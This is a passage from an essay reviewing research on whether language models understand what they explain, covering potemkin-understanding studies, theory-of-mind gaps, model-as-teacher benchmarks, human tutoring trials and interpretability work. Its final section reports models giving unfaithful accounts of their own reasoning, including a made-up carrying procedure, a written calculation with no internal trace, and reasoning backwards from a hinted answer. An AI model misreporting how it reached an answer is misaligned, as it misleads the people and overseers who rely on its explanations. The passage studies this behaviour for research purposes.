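| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate of 0.55 in the first row means that about 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean no better than chance. They did not double the other two rates.

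In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". When asked, it also correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

A single definition may be too small a keystone. Most teachers would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more classification questions. Performance on these questions improved only modestly with the larger keystones.

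The definitions could hardly have been strong evidence of understanding anyway, because the models got only 13 of 224 wrong. If the model did not understand the concept in a fifth of the cases, about 45, it still gave a correct definition in at least 32 of them, or 71 per cent. A correct definition would then be at most about 1.4 times as likely when the model understood the concept as when it didn't, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of understanding to no more than 58 per cent. The fifth is a guess, and a smaller share would allow a higher ratio, but the calculation shows why passing a test that nearly every model passes can't be much evidence.

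### Do models agree with themselves?

A model that fails to use a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it might have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models generate five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether each item was an example. The incoherence score is the share of cases in which the model contradicted itself, again doubled so that random answers would score 1. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

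Another procedure is automatic and needs no prepared set of concepts. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers each one, and grades its own answers in separate queries. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that. The model gave an unexpected grade about 31 per cent of the time, which makes the doubled rate 0.62.

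Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the method misses any wrong answers that the model accepts. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins and then rejected the answer. The answer was right and the grade was wrong, because the children of two brothers are first cousins, the grandchildren are second cousins and the great-grandchildren are third cousins.

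Such a mistake isn't necessarily a misunderstanding, since a person who knows what a third cousin is can still lose count of the generations. The model may also have failed to make its "subtly wrong" answer wrong, and accepting that answer would then be correct but still count as a potemkin. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often models make mistakes than of how often they misunderstand.

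*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) uses a similar design. A model explains a topic, writes multiple-choice questions from its explanation, and then answers them without seeing the explanation. The models were worse at answering the questions than their fluent explanations suggested. Their scores correlated fairly weakly (0.361) with scores on a standard benchmark. Since the model also writes the answer key, a low score might be due to bad questions.

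### What the potemkin rates leave open

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tests to a matched group of people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. That is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for some of the game theory tasks. One task asks for a three-by-three table in which all the payoffs are different and an exact number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Many students who can define Pareto optimality would presumably fail this task.

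The results by subject suggest that the constraints mattered. On game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task for concepts they had defined correctly. On generation tasks about psychological biases, Gemini's failure rate was 0.18 and Claude's was zero. Classifying biases was much harder, with rates from 0.62 to 0.82. For that task, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. A single psychologist would probably disagree with the majority fairly often.

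*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the missing human baseline. It notes that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and that Mancoridis and colleagues give no way to prove that a keystone is sufficient. Still, its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post fairly objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but it then halves all three columns. Only the classification rates had been doubled, so the post understates the failure rates for generating and editing by half.

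The experiment by Chi and colleagues supports the objection about people, because the physics students who later did badly on the problems had stated Newton's laws as well as the others. If people can give a definition and then misapply it, giving the definition doesn't establish that they understand it either. The experiment therefore shows that a definition is weak evidence of understanding in a model, but it cannot show how much stronger the same evidence would be in a person.

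Defining a concept also takes much less than teaching it. A model can find a definition of a haiku in any dictionary, but a teacher must respond to a learner who counts syllables wrongly. The 94.2 per cent result comes from one of the easiest explanation tests to pass by reciting. A model that could clear up an unfamiliar mistake might have a much lower potemkin rate.

Even a clear failure doesn't show that a model has no understanding. Queloz and Beckmann point out that GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and find the error in its own poem, so its apparent understanding had some basis. They suggest the model may have had a reliable mechanism for rhyme that did not control what it wrote. In one study they cite, language models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100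 per cent.

Queloz and Beckmann also revisit the model trained on Manhattan taxi directions, whose invented roads seemed to show that it had no map. With a colleague, they recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from inside the network. The model made mistakes mainly on forced detours and on routes twice as long as those in training, when the mechanism that located the taxi on the map became unreliable. They therefore distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how reliably it guides the model's behaviour, and someone who relies on the model for directions needs both.

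### Knowing what someone believes

The best evidence of a gap between stating something and applying it comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,147 very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. All three answers depend on the fact that Mary can't see into the can.

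The current version of the study covers 21 models. The recent leading models were over 95 per cent accurate on what the character knew, but most of them, including GPT-5, scored at least 30 per cent lower on what the character would do. The exception was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored 84.1 per cent. Gu and colleagues also report that people are more consistent than the models across the three questions. The potemkin experiment lacked this kind of comparison with people.

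In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested three small open models on the same stories. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two options would get 50 per cent, so the model was making a systematic error, perhaps by choosing what someone who knew about the mould ought to do.

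Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack the ability to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the ability and fail to use it. They tried several kinds of help:

- A reminder about the character's mental state raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent.
- An answered example from a similar story raised it to 66.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.
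- The reminder combined with a brief round of extra training raised it to 69.7 per cent.

Much of the failure was therefore recoverable, which favours the second explanation. But a reminder can supply part of the missing step, and Saxena and colleagues accept that recovery does not prove the model had all the knowledge it needed. The gap also varies with the test. On DynToM, another set of stories, Qwen2.5-7B did 7.3 percentage points better at applying what it knew about mental states than at identifying them.

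### Rules, lists and test suites

Chen, Chen and colleagues measured a similar gap in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), using a task that needs almost no knowledge. A model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version it lists all the words that fit, and in the other it judges each word separately. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's chosen words that fit the rule with the share of all fitting words that it chose. A perfect score is 1.

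The largest open model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.77 at judging and 0.48 at listing. The smallest, with three billion weights, scored 0.60 and 0.26. Yet when that small model wrote the rule as a short computer program, and a computer ran the program on the words, the score was 0.999. The model could state the rule almost perfectly but could not reliably carry it out in one pass. (The prompt had already supplied the rule, so stating it was mostly translation.)

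These models had to answer immediately. A person who had to name every word with a double letter after one glance would probably miss some too, and would do better by going through the list. The researchers gave two stronger models a chance to do that by allowing them a small amount of reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. With reasoning, the difference fell to 0.008 for GPT-5.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and to 0.035 for Claude Opus 4.8.

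Reasoning helped less when the models wrote test suites, sets of checks that a correct program should pass. With reasoning, Opus's gap between judging programs and writing tests for them shrank from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1's did not shrink. In the main experiment, the suites written by Qwen models accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs, often because the model had chosen a sensible input and then worked out the wrong result for it. When the researchers replaced the wrong results with a correct program's output, one model's usable suites still caught 94.6 per cent of the faulty programs, so that model had chosen useful inputs but failed to work out the right results for them.

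A model can write down a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "knowing-doing gap". Running the algorithm on a computer avoids this failure. But as with the search for ten points in the midpoint problem, we then have to distinguish what the model understands from what the model and the computer can do together.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

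Reasoning before answering has nearly closed the gap on tasks where a model can apply a stated rule one step at a time. The evidence is more mixed on tasks where the model has to notice that something it knows is relevant, or where no short rule gives the answer. In the 2025 experiment, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest potemkin rate for classifying game theory examples, 0.18, but one of the two highest overall rates for editing, 0.52. Its automatically computed lower bound on the potemkin rate was also higher than DeepSeek-V3's, 0.50 against 0.38, even though it contradicted itself less. The reason might be that reasoning models write themselves harder questions, but nobody has shown this.

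Two studies from 2026 compare how well weaker and stronger models carry out a plan. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests them on markets in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it described a correct strategy in 25.9 per cent of cases and carried one out equally often. However, the paper's figures suggest that these were partly different cases, and that in 14.8 per cent of cases the model described a correct strategy without carrying it out.

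*InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark on the methods of well-known investors, finds that weaker models are much worse at applying the methods than at describing them, and that the gap is subtler in the leading models. It argues that training on text alone can't close the gap, because people turn knowledge of facts into skill through practice. If that is right, the gap should shrink as developers add reinforcement learning, which gives models practice at solving problems. The results for reasoning models fit this prediction, although those models also have more time to think.

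Recent models' explanations can still go wrong. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions in which the researchers had removed or altered something important. All the models missed 69 of the faulty definitions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing condition in its reasoning and then rated the incomplete definition as correct. It evidently knew the condition, and people often miss gaps in the same way. The researchers think people would also find some of these faults hard to spot.

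Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent ones in any of these experiments, and a current model would very likely complete the ABAB poem correctly. But a narrower gap between explaining and applying does not by itself make an explanation better evidence. Suppose that models now understand 90 per cent of the solutions in some test, and that the likelihood ratio for a good explanation is still 1.2. A good explanation would raise the probability of understanding only from 90 to about 92 per cent, because models would be able to apply most of the solutions whether or not anyone asked for an explanation. To measure the ratio, researchers would have to find solutions that current models cannot apply to changed problems, and count how often the models explain those solutions well.

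## What experiments with model teachers have found

Researchers have now run teaching tests on dozens of models, nearly always with another model as the learner. A few trials have used people.

### A lesson in three rounds

Zhou and colleagues' test, Teach2Eval, draws about 15,000 questions from 60 existing datasets. In one question, Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and a small student model has to choose the fewest miles she can walk in February from 40, 36, 44 and 28. The student might count walks on 1, 4 and 7 February and so on, which makes ten walks and 40 miles. A good teacher would say that this is wrong and point out that the first walk could fall on 2 or 3 February, which leaves nine walks and 36 miles. The student then sees its previous answer and the new guidance, and answers again. The test ends after three rounds of guidance.

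Let P₀(S) be the share of questions that student S gets right before the lesson, and P₃(S) the share after the third round. With M students, the teacher's score is the average student gain:

score = (1/M) × Σⱼ [P₃(Sⱼ) − P₀(Sⱼ)]

A teacher's score falls when a student abandons a right answer. Zhou and colleagues tested 26 teachers on four students from different model families, each with one to two billion weights. The teachers' scores ranged from 0.9 percentage points for Yi1.5-6B to 10.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have since replaced all 26 teachers.

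The student retries the question it has just answered. It only has to choose the right option for Suzanne's walks, and it isn't tested on a similar question, such as one about a person who walks every fourth day. The gain therefore shows that the student got more answers right with help, but not whether it learned a method.

Zhou and colleagues say the teacher cannot see the options, which should stop it from simply naming one. But the teacher prompt they print for Suzanne's problem lists all four options. In a lesson they reproduce, the teacher confirms that the student's total of 298 is correct and tells the student to look for that number among the options.

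Simply telling a student whether its answer is right can raise its score. If a question has four options, a student that learns its answer is wrong and picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. The best teacher's students corrected only 20.9 per cent of their wrong answers after the first comment. Accurate verdicts alone could have produced a gain of this size, and giving them takes more skill at solving problems than at teaching. The teacher's guidance may still have contributed something, because the teacher misjudged about a quarter of first answers and small models often ignore advice.

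### Agreement with a leaderboard

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for the test is that it ranks models in much the same order as other rankings do. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The teaching scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the mathematics ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When the same models answered the questions themselves, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.78 with that ranking. With the ranking on LiveBench, another benchmark, the correlations were 0.92 for teaching and 0.71 for answering.

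These correlations suggest that the teaching test measures general ability well. One reason may be that it separates the models more than their own scores on the questions do. Thirteen of the 26 models got between 74 and 80 per cent of the questions right, so small differences decided their order. The same thirteen produced gains from 5.5 to 10.1 points when they taught.

Neither leaderboard measures understanding. Larger models generally scored higher within each family, so anything else that improves with size would also agree with the leaderboards, including how many explanations a model remembers. Perfect agreement would slightly weaken the claim that teaching reveals something answers do not, because the teaching test would then rank the models in the same order as the tests it was meant to improve on. A correlation across models also cannot show whether a particular model understands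 a particular solution.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on understanding more directly. To imitate contamination, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer some of the questions, kept 3,000 of its correct answers, and trained six models on them. Most of the six then answered more questions correctly but taught worse, while the two stronger ones, Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4, hardly changed. So having the answers did not make the models better teachers, and someone who trusts teaching tests would have predicted this. The decline is harder to interpret, because training a small model on thousands of finished answers can make it worse at conversation, and therefore at teaching, even if it understands as much as before.

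### Lessons that never mention the question

*TeachBench* avoids the most obvious weakness of this design by never showing the teacher the question on which the student will be tested. The questions come from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. The teacher receives only the syllabus points that a question draws on, such as the definition of a function. In a lesson of up to 30 turns, it explains each point, sets small exercises, and decides when the student is ready to move on. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers the exam question with the whole lesson in its context.

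The student answered the 166 mathematics questions many times over under each of these conditions:

| What the student had before answering | Mathematics score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.5% | – |
| The list of syllabus points | 64.9% | +4.4 |
| A lesson from a copy of itself | 66.5% | +6.0 |
| A lesson from GPT-5 | 67.6% | +7.1 |
| A lesson from Qwen3-235B, the best teacher | 68.2% | +7.6 |
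| A lesson from GPT-5, which also had worked examples | 64.6% | +4.1 |

The bare list alone accounted for more than half of the best teacher's gain. Using a copy of the student as the teacher added another 1.6 points, although the copy presumably understood no more mathematics than the student. The best teacher beat that copy by 1.6 points, which is fewer than three questions out of 166. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than a model with seven billion weights, so one would expect a much larger difference if the gain mainly measured the teacher's understanding.

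The results for repeated attempts help to explain this. Without a lesson, the student got 87.4 per cent of the questions right at least once in four tries, and no teacher raised that figure by more than 0.4 points. The lessons mostly made the student more consistent on questions it could already answer some of the time, which requires little of a teacher.

In physics, chemistry, biology and geography, the student did worse after the lessons. Its physics score fell from 71.9 to 68.9 per cent after lessons from GPT-5, but this does not show that GPT-5 fails to understand school physics. The list of syllabus points alone had lowered the score to 66.7 per cent, so the extra text probably distracted the student, and GPT-5's lessons recovered part of the loss.

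Worked examples also made the lessons less effective. *TeachBench* reports that teachers with examples spent the lesson correcting the student's mistakes on those examples and said less about the general idea. Good human teachers use examples all the time, so this looks like a weakness in how these models teach, though not obviously in what they understand.

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), came closer to testing transfer. A teacher model explained some problems to a student model, which was then tested without help on others from the same dataset. The explanations improved the student's answers to the new problems, but deliberately misleading explanations could reduce a student's accuracy to chance. A student model that follows its teacher this closely will also gain from correct statements it has not understood.

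### Working out what the learner lacks

A responsive teacher has to understand the learner as well as the solution. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) isolated understanding of the learner with a puzzle they had previously given to people. A learner moves down a network of circles, each worth some points, and tries to collect as many points as possible, but knows only some of the connections between circles. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection.

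In the example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second circle also connects to one worth 3. The learner would have taken that connection if they had known about it, so the teacher can infer that they did not. Revealing it raises the learner's total to 6.

An ideal teacher considers every set of connections K that the learner might know. It weighs each set by how probable it is given the route, and reveals the connection x with the greatest expected benefit:

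U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × [V(K + x) − V(K)]

V is the most points that a learner with that knowledge could collect. A teacher with a simpler strategy could ignore the learner and reveal whichever connection joins the circles with the most points. Both strategies lead to the same choice in the example, so Harootonian and colleagues needed many networks to tell them apart.

One study tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and calculated which strategy best predicted each model's choices. For most models, it was the ideal teacher strategy. People were more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others following the points.

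In a second experiment, people taught better when they first had to mark three connections that the learner probably did not know, and the benefit lasted after the marking stopped. The models also marked sensible connections, but they did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. They may already have been reasoning about the learner and had little to gain, or their marking and teaching may rely on separate processes, much as Queloz and Beckmann suggest for explaining and doing. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a rule that imitates the ideal teacher's choices without representing what the learner knows.

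The learner in this puzzle is also unusually easy to understand, because it plans perfectly and all its beliefs are true. Someone who thinks the four classes in the midpoint proof are quadrants has a false belief, so no missing connection would explain what that person says.

Models do much worse at predicting where real people go wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models exam questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult each question was. They compared the estimates with results from real candidates in medicine, English and two parts of the SAT, an American university admission test. The average rank correlation was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the candidates' results, and they tended to be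 too low.

Asking the models to imagine a weak student did not reliably help. According to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, models playing a weak student kept answering correctly, and their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's estimates over several imagined students did help, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, so the models evidently have some relevant knowledge that asking once does not bring out. Human teachers might not do much better, since examiners try out new questions on large groups of candidates because they find difficulty hard to predict.

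A model may therefore understand why the midpoint proof works and still teach it badly, because it fails to predict that a 12-year-old will think of quadrants.

### Good solvers and good teachers

If teaching ability simply followed from solving ability, a teaching test would add nothing to an ordinary exam. The two do come apart in Zhou and colleagues' results:

| Teacher | Own accuracy | Correct verdicts on students' first answers | Student gain |
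|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.9% | 53.8% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 71.1% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.2% | 74.1% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.9% | 74.5% | 10.1 |

The model in the first row has seven billion weights, half as many as Qwen2.5-14B. It got far fewer questions right, but its students gained about as much as Qwen2.5-14B's students did, and they gained more on reasoning questions, 8.7 points against 5.8. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy of all 26 models but ranked eleventh as a teacher.

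The small model's verdicts were little better than chance, so its success as a teacher is unlikely to have come from telling students when they were wrong. It may instead have set out steps that they could follow, since its developers had trained it on the written reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its measured accuracy may also understate its ability, because Zhou and colleagues limited replies to about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and models of this type often need more than that to reach an answer. A good solution that is cut off halfway is marked wrong, even though a student can still use it.

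In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) reported a trade-off between solving and teaching. They gave eight models school mathematics problems to solve and conversations in which a student had made a mistake. They trained a small model to judge each reply to the student against a human teacher's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for mathematics, solved 88 per cent of the problems, but the judge preferred its replies to the teacher's only 6 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B solved 60 per cent, and the judge preferred its replies 64 per cent of the time.

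"Trade-off" is probably too strong a word for the relationship between solving and teaching. LearnLM, which Google built for tutoring, solved the most problems, 94 per cent, and also won 64 per cent of its comparisons. Across the eight models, the two scores had a correlation of about −0.06, so in this small group solving ability predicted almost nothing about teaching ability.

A win in these comparisons also doesn't show that a student learned anything. Macina and colleagues trained the judge to prefer hints and questions to replies that give away part of the solution. The mathematics specialist may well have lost because it wrote out the whole solution, as it had been trained to do. GPT-4o won half of its comparisons after a short instruction to reply like an experienced teacher, and 82 per cent after a longer one that described good tutoring. Its understanding of the mathematics cannot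 have changed between the two. As with the children and their prompt cards, a poor lesson may reflect habit rather than a lack of understanding.

One result is harder to attribute to style. Llama-3.1-70B solved 91 per cent of the ordinary problems, but when a student in the conversation had already proposed a wrong answer, it reached the right one only 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 84 per cent of the time. Llama may have continued tutoring when it should have given an answer, or the student's mistake may have misled it. If the mistake misled it, its grasp of these problems was too fragile for teaching, because teachers often have to respond to wrong answers.

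### Explaining a solution someone else found

Teachers rarely discover what they teach. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, built this fact into the training of a model. At Sakana AI, a Japanese company, they gave a small model both a problem and its solution, and rewarded it for writing an explanation that connects the two. The reward had two parts:

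reward = r_SS − λ × r_KL

The term r_SS measures how well the explanation leads a student model to the solution. After the student reads the problem and the explanation, the researchers record the probability it gives to each piece of the known solution. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and add a weighted term for the least probable piece, so that the teacher is penalized for neglecting even one difficult step.

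On its own, this term would reward a teacher for repeating the solution. The term r_KL discourages this. For each piece of the explanation, it compares what the teacher would write after seeing the solution with what the student would expect after seeing only the problem and the explanation so far. The penalty is large when a step would make sense only to someone who already knew the answer. The researchers again combine the average with the worst case, so that a single leap is not averaged away in a long explanation. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

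In the midpoint proof, an explanation that opens with "sort the points into four classes by even and odd" would surprise a student who has read only the problem. The same step would be much less surprising if the explanation began with the midpoint formula and pointed out that a sum must be even for its half to be whole. The penalty could therefore encourage explanations that show where the trick comes from, which a reader who checks the proof line by line fails to see.

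Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with seven billion weights in this way and had it explain roughly 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. They then trained student models on the explanations. Other researchers had already trained the same students on tidied-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly a hundred times as large as the teacher. The table gives the students' scores on a mathematics competition, a set of harder school problems, and graduate-level science questions.

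| Student and test | Before training | After DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | After the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| 7B, MATH 500 | 74.2% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 37.8% | 42.4% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 32B, MATH 500 | 84.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| 32B, GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.6% |

The small teacher's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 is slight. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 32B student solved 20 after training with the small teacher and 19 after training with DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's own ability makes the result much more striking. It started out as Qwen2.5-7B, which solved three of the problems, and its explanations helped the larger model go from eight to 20. The teacher had not explained any of these problems, so the students had learned something they could apply to new ones.

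This is good evidence that a model can teach people or programs that are better at solving problems than it is, but it is not evidence against the claim that teaching requires understanding. Nearly everyone who understands the midpoint proof learned it from someone else, and a teacher who could never have found a solution may still understand why it works after reading it. Finding a proof requires trying many ideas that fail, which the teacher didn't have to do because its prompt contained the solution.

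But the students' success is also weak evidence that the teacher understood the solutions. Each explanation came with a correct solution that someone else had supplied, which accounts for part of that success. The students may also have learned a general habit of working slowly and checking results. A 32B student that already knew the necessary mathematics could have learned this even from explanations that often missed the main idea of the solution. Cetin and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the structure of written reasoning matters to a student model, perhaps more than its correctness.

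A further experiment counts somewhat against that reading. In the countdown task, a solver must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher, which had not been trained on this task, explained solutions to 16,000 such puzzles. A student trained on these explanations did better than one trained on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, and better than students trained only on the general mathematics and programming material. The student therefore learned something specific to countdown from the explanations, although much of it may have come from the worked solutions that accompanied them.

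### Proofs without an exposition

By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude was verified in Lean before anyone tried to teach it. Alpöge released the code without a paper, so very little of the model's own exposition is public.

No teaching test could make the proof's correctness more certain, but its correctness doesn't settle whether the model understands it. A system could in principle assemble a proof from many small steps, each of which it can justify, without understanding why the whole proof works. It would be like the careful reader of the midpoint proof who still finds the four classes arbitrary. However, a missing paper is not good evidence that the model could not write one, since Lean doesn't need an exposition to check a proof, and a model that explains well may not have tried yet.

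A new proof is an unusually good subject for an explanation test because the model has no existing explanation to repeat. The probability that a model would explain the proof well without understanding it should be far lower than the 0.75 in the invented example of the midpoint proof, so a good explanation would be stronger evidence of understanding. This advantage lasts only until mathematicians publish their own explanations and later models train on them.

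It also matters who explains such a proof. If mathematicians rewrite it in a shorter, more readable form, the new version can be used to teach a class, but it is evidence of their understanding and not the model's. A different model that reads the code and explains it is, like Sakana's teacher, working from a solution it did not find. An examiner who wants to know whether the original model understands the proof has to question that model, ideally about which parts of the proof would fail if some assumption changed.

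### Human learners

Student models are convenient, but they differ from human students. Their attention never lapses, they accept nearly everything they are told, and they may already have been trained on the subject. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers find simulated students unrealistically attentive, and that in comparisons with real learners, simulated students make different mistakes and learn differently.

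Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors published up to the end of August 2026, and classified each by the strongest evidence it gave about learners. Twelve studies looked only at a component of the tutor or at its responses, 49 judged the quality of the teaching, and 17 measured how learners did on a task or in the conversation. Only ten measured learning in people, and just one of those tested transfer or how much learners remembered later, the outcomes that would best distinguish learning a method from picking up an answer. Many of the 88 studies had other aims, as Adak and colleagues point out, so these counts don't mean that the studies failed.

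The ten studies show that these tutors can help. A randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that help written by ChatGPT produced the same learning gains in mathematics as help written by human tutors. However, students who used a system called Ruffle&Riley were more engaged than those who only read the material, but did not learn significantly more in the short term.

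Reading is a useful comparison because a textbook understands nothing. If learners gain no more from a tutor than from reading a textbook, their gains are no evidence that the tutor contributed any understanding of its own. Equal gains from ChatGPT and human tutors are ambiguous, because ChatGPT may have understood the mathematics as well as the tutors did, or the exercises may have needed only help that anyone could copy from a good book.

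A five-month trial in high schools by Chung and colleagues (2026), also in the review, combined a language-model tutor with a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose what each student should practise next. This system adjusted the difficulty of the problems based on how the student interacted with the tutor. The outcome measure was more demanding than most because students took a final exam without any help from the tutor. Those who had practised in the adaptive sequence did better than those who had been given a fixed sequence of problems.

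The exam without help improves on the tests with student models, where the lesson usually stays in view while the student answers. The high-school students had to rely on what they had learned. But the trial compared two ways of choosing practice problems, so its result provides little evidence about the tutor's explanations. A system can learn to give an easier problem to a student who has just failed two, even if it understands neither of them. To use a trial like this as evidence of the tutor's understanding, researchers would have to give everyone the same practice, vary only who writes the explanations, and include exam questions that the explanations did not cover.

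## Whether the explanation describes how the model got the answer

A teacher can explain a method without having used it to get the answer. A model might answer "five" to the midpoint problem because it remembers the number, and then explain with real insight why five points are enough. Understanding the solution is therefore different from understanding how it reached its own answer, and a good lesson on the solution can be quite wrong about the model's process. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the model's answer. A faithful explanation may teach no mathematics, as when a student truthfully says "I guessed."

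### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found two different processes running in parallel inside the model.

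One route estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other route looks up only the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry, because the rough total already includes the ones digits' contribution and only has to be accurate to within about five.

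The model's explanation was right about one step, since the model had memorised that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, as many people have. The researchers found nothing that matched the carrying or the separate sum of the tens in its explanation.

A single unit of a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so to find these routes, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the first using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for a total near 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as a grid of separate points. They then traced which features strengthened which others as the model computed 95. The model used the same features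 in the conversation where it gave its schoolbook account.

Such a trace is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing that model's internal activity. When they suppressed the features for rough size, the last-digit route continued as before. In another test, the model had to supply the year for a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9.

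The method can still miss a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases show only a small fraction of what the model does. The second network only approximates the first, and its features can't account for the difference. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, although later work has begun to trace that too. The model could therefore have contained a carrying procedure that the method missed. But the two routes are enough to produce 95, so carrying is unlikely to have been the main source of the answer.

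Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the explanation and the process differ. The model probably learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do them internally without such a guide. The article also shows that one model can give both faithful and unfaithful explanations. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its internal activity included the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written explanation sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

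### Whether an unfaithful explanation is evidence of understanding

A sceptic could use the addition case to argue as follows:

1. To understand a solution is to have reached the answer by grasping why the solution works.
2. An explanation is evidence of this only if it describes how the explainer reached the answer.
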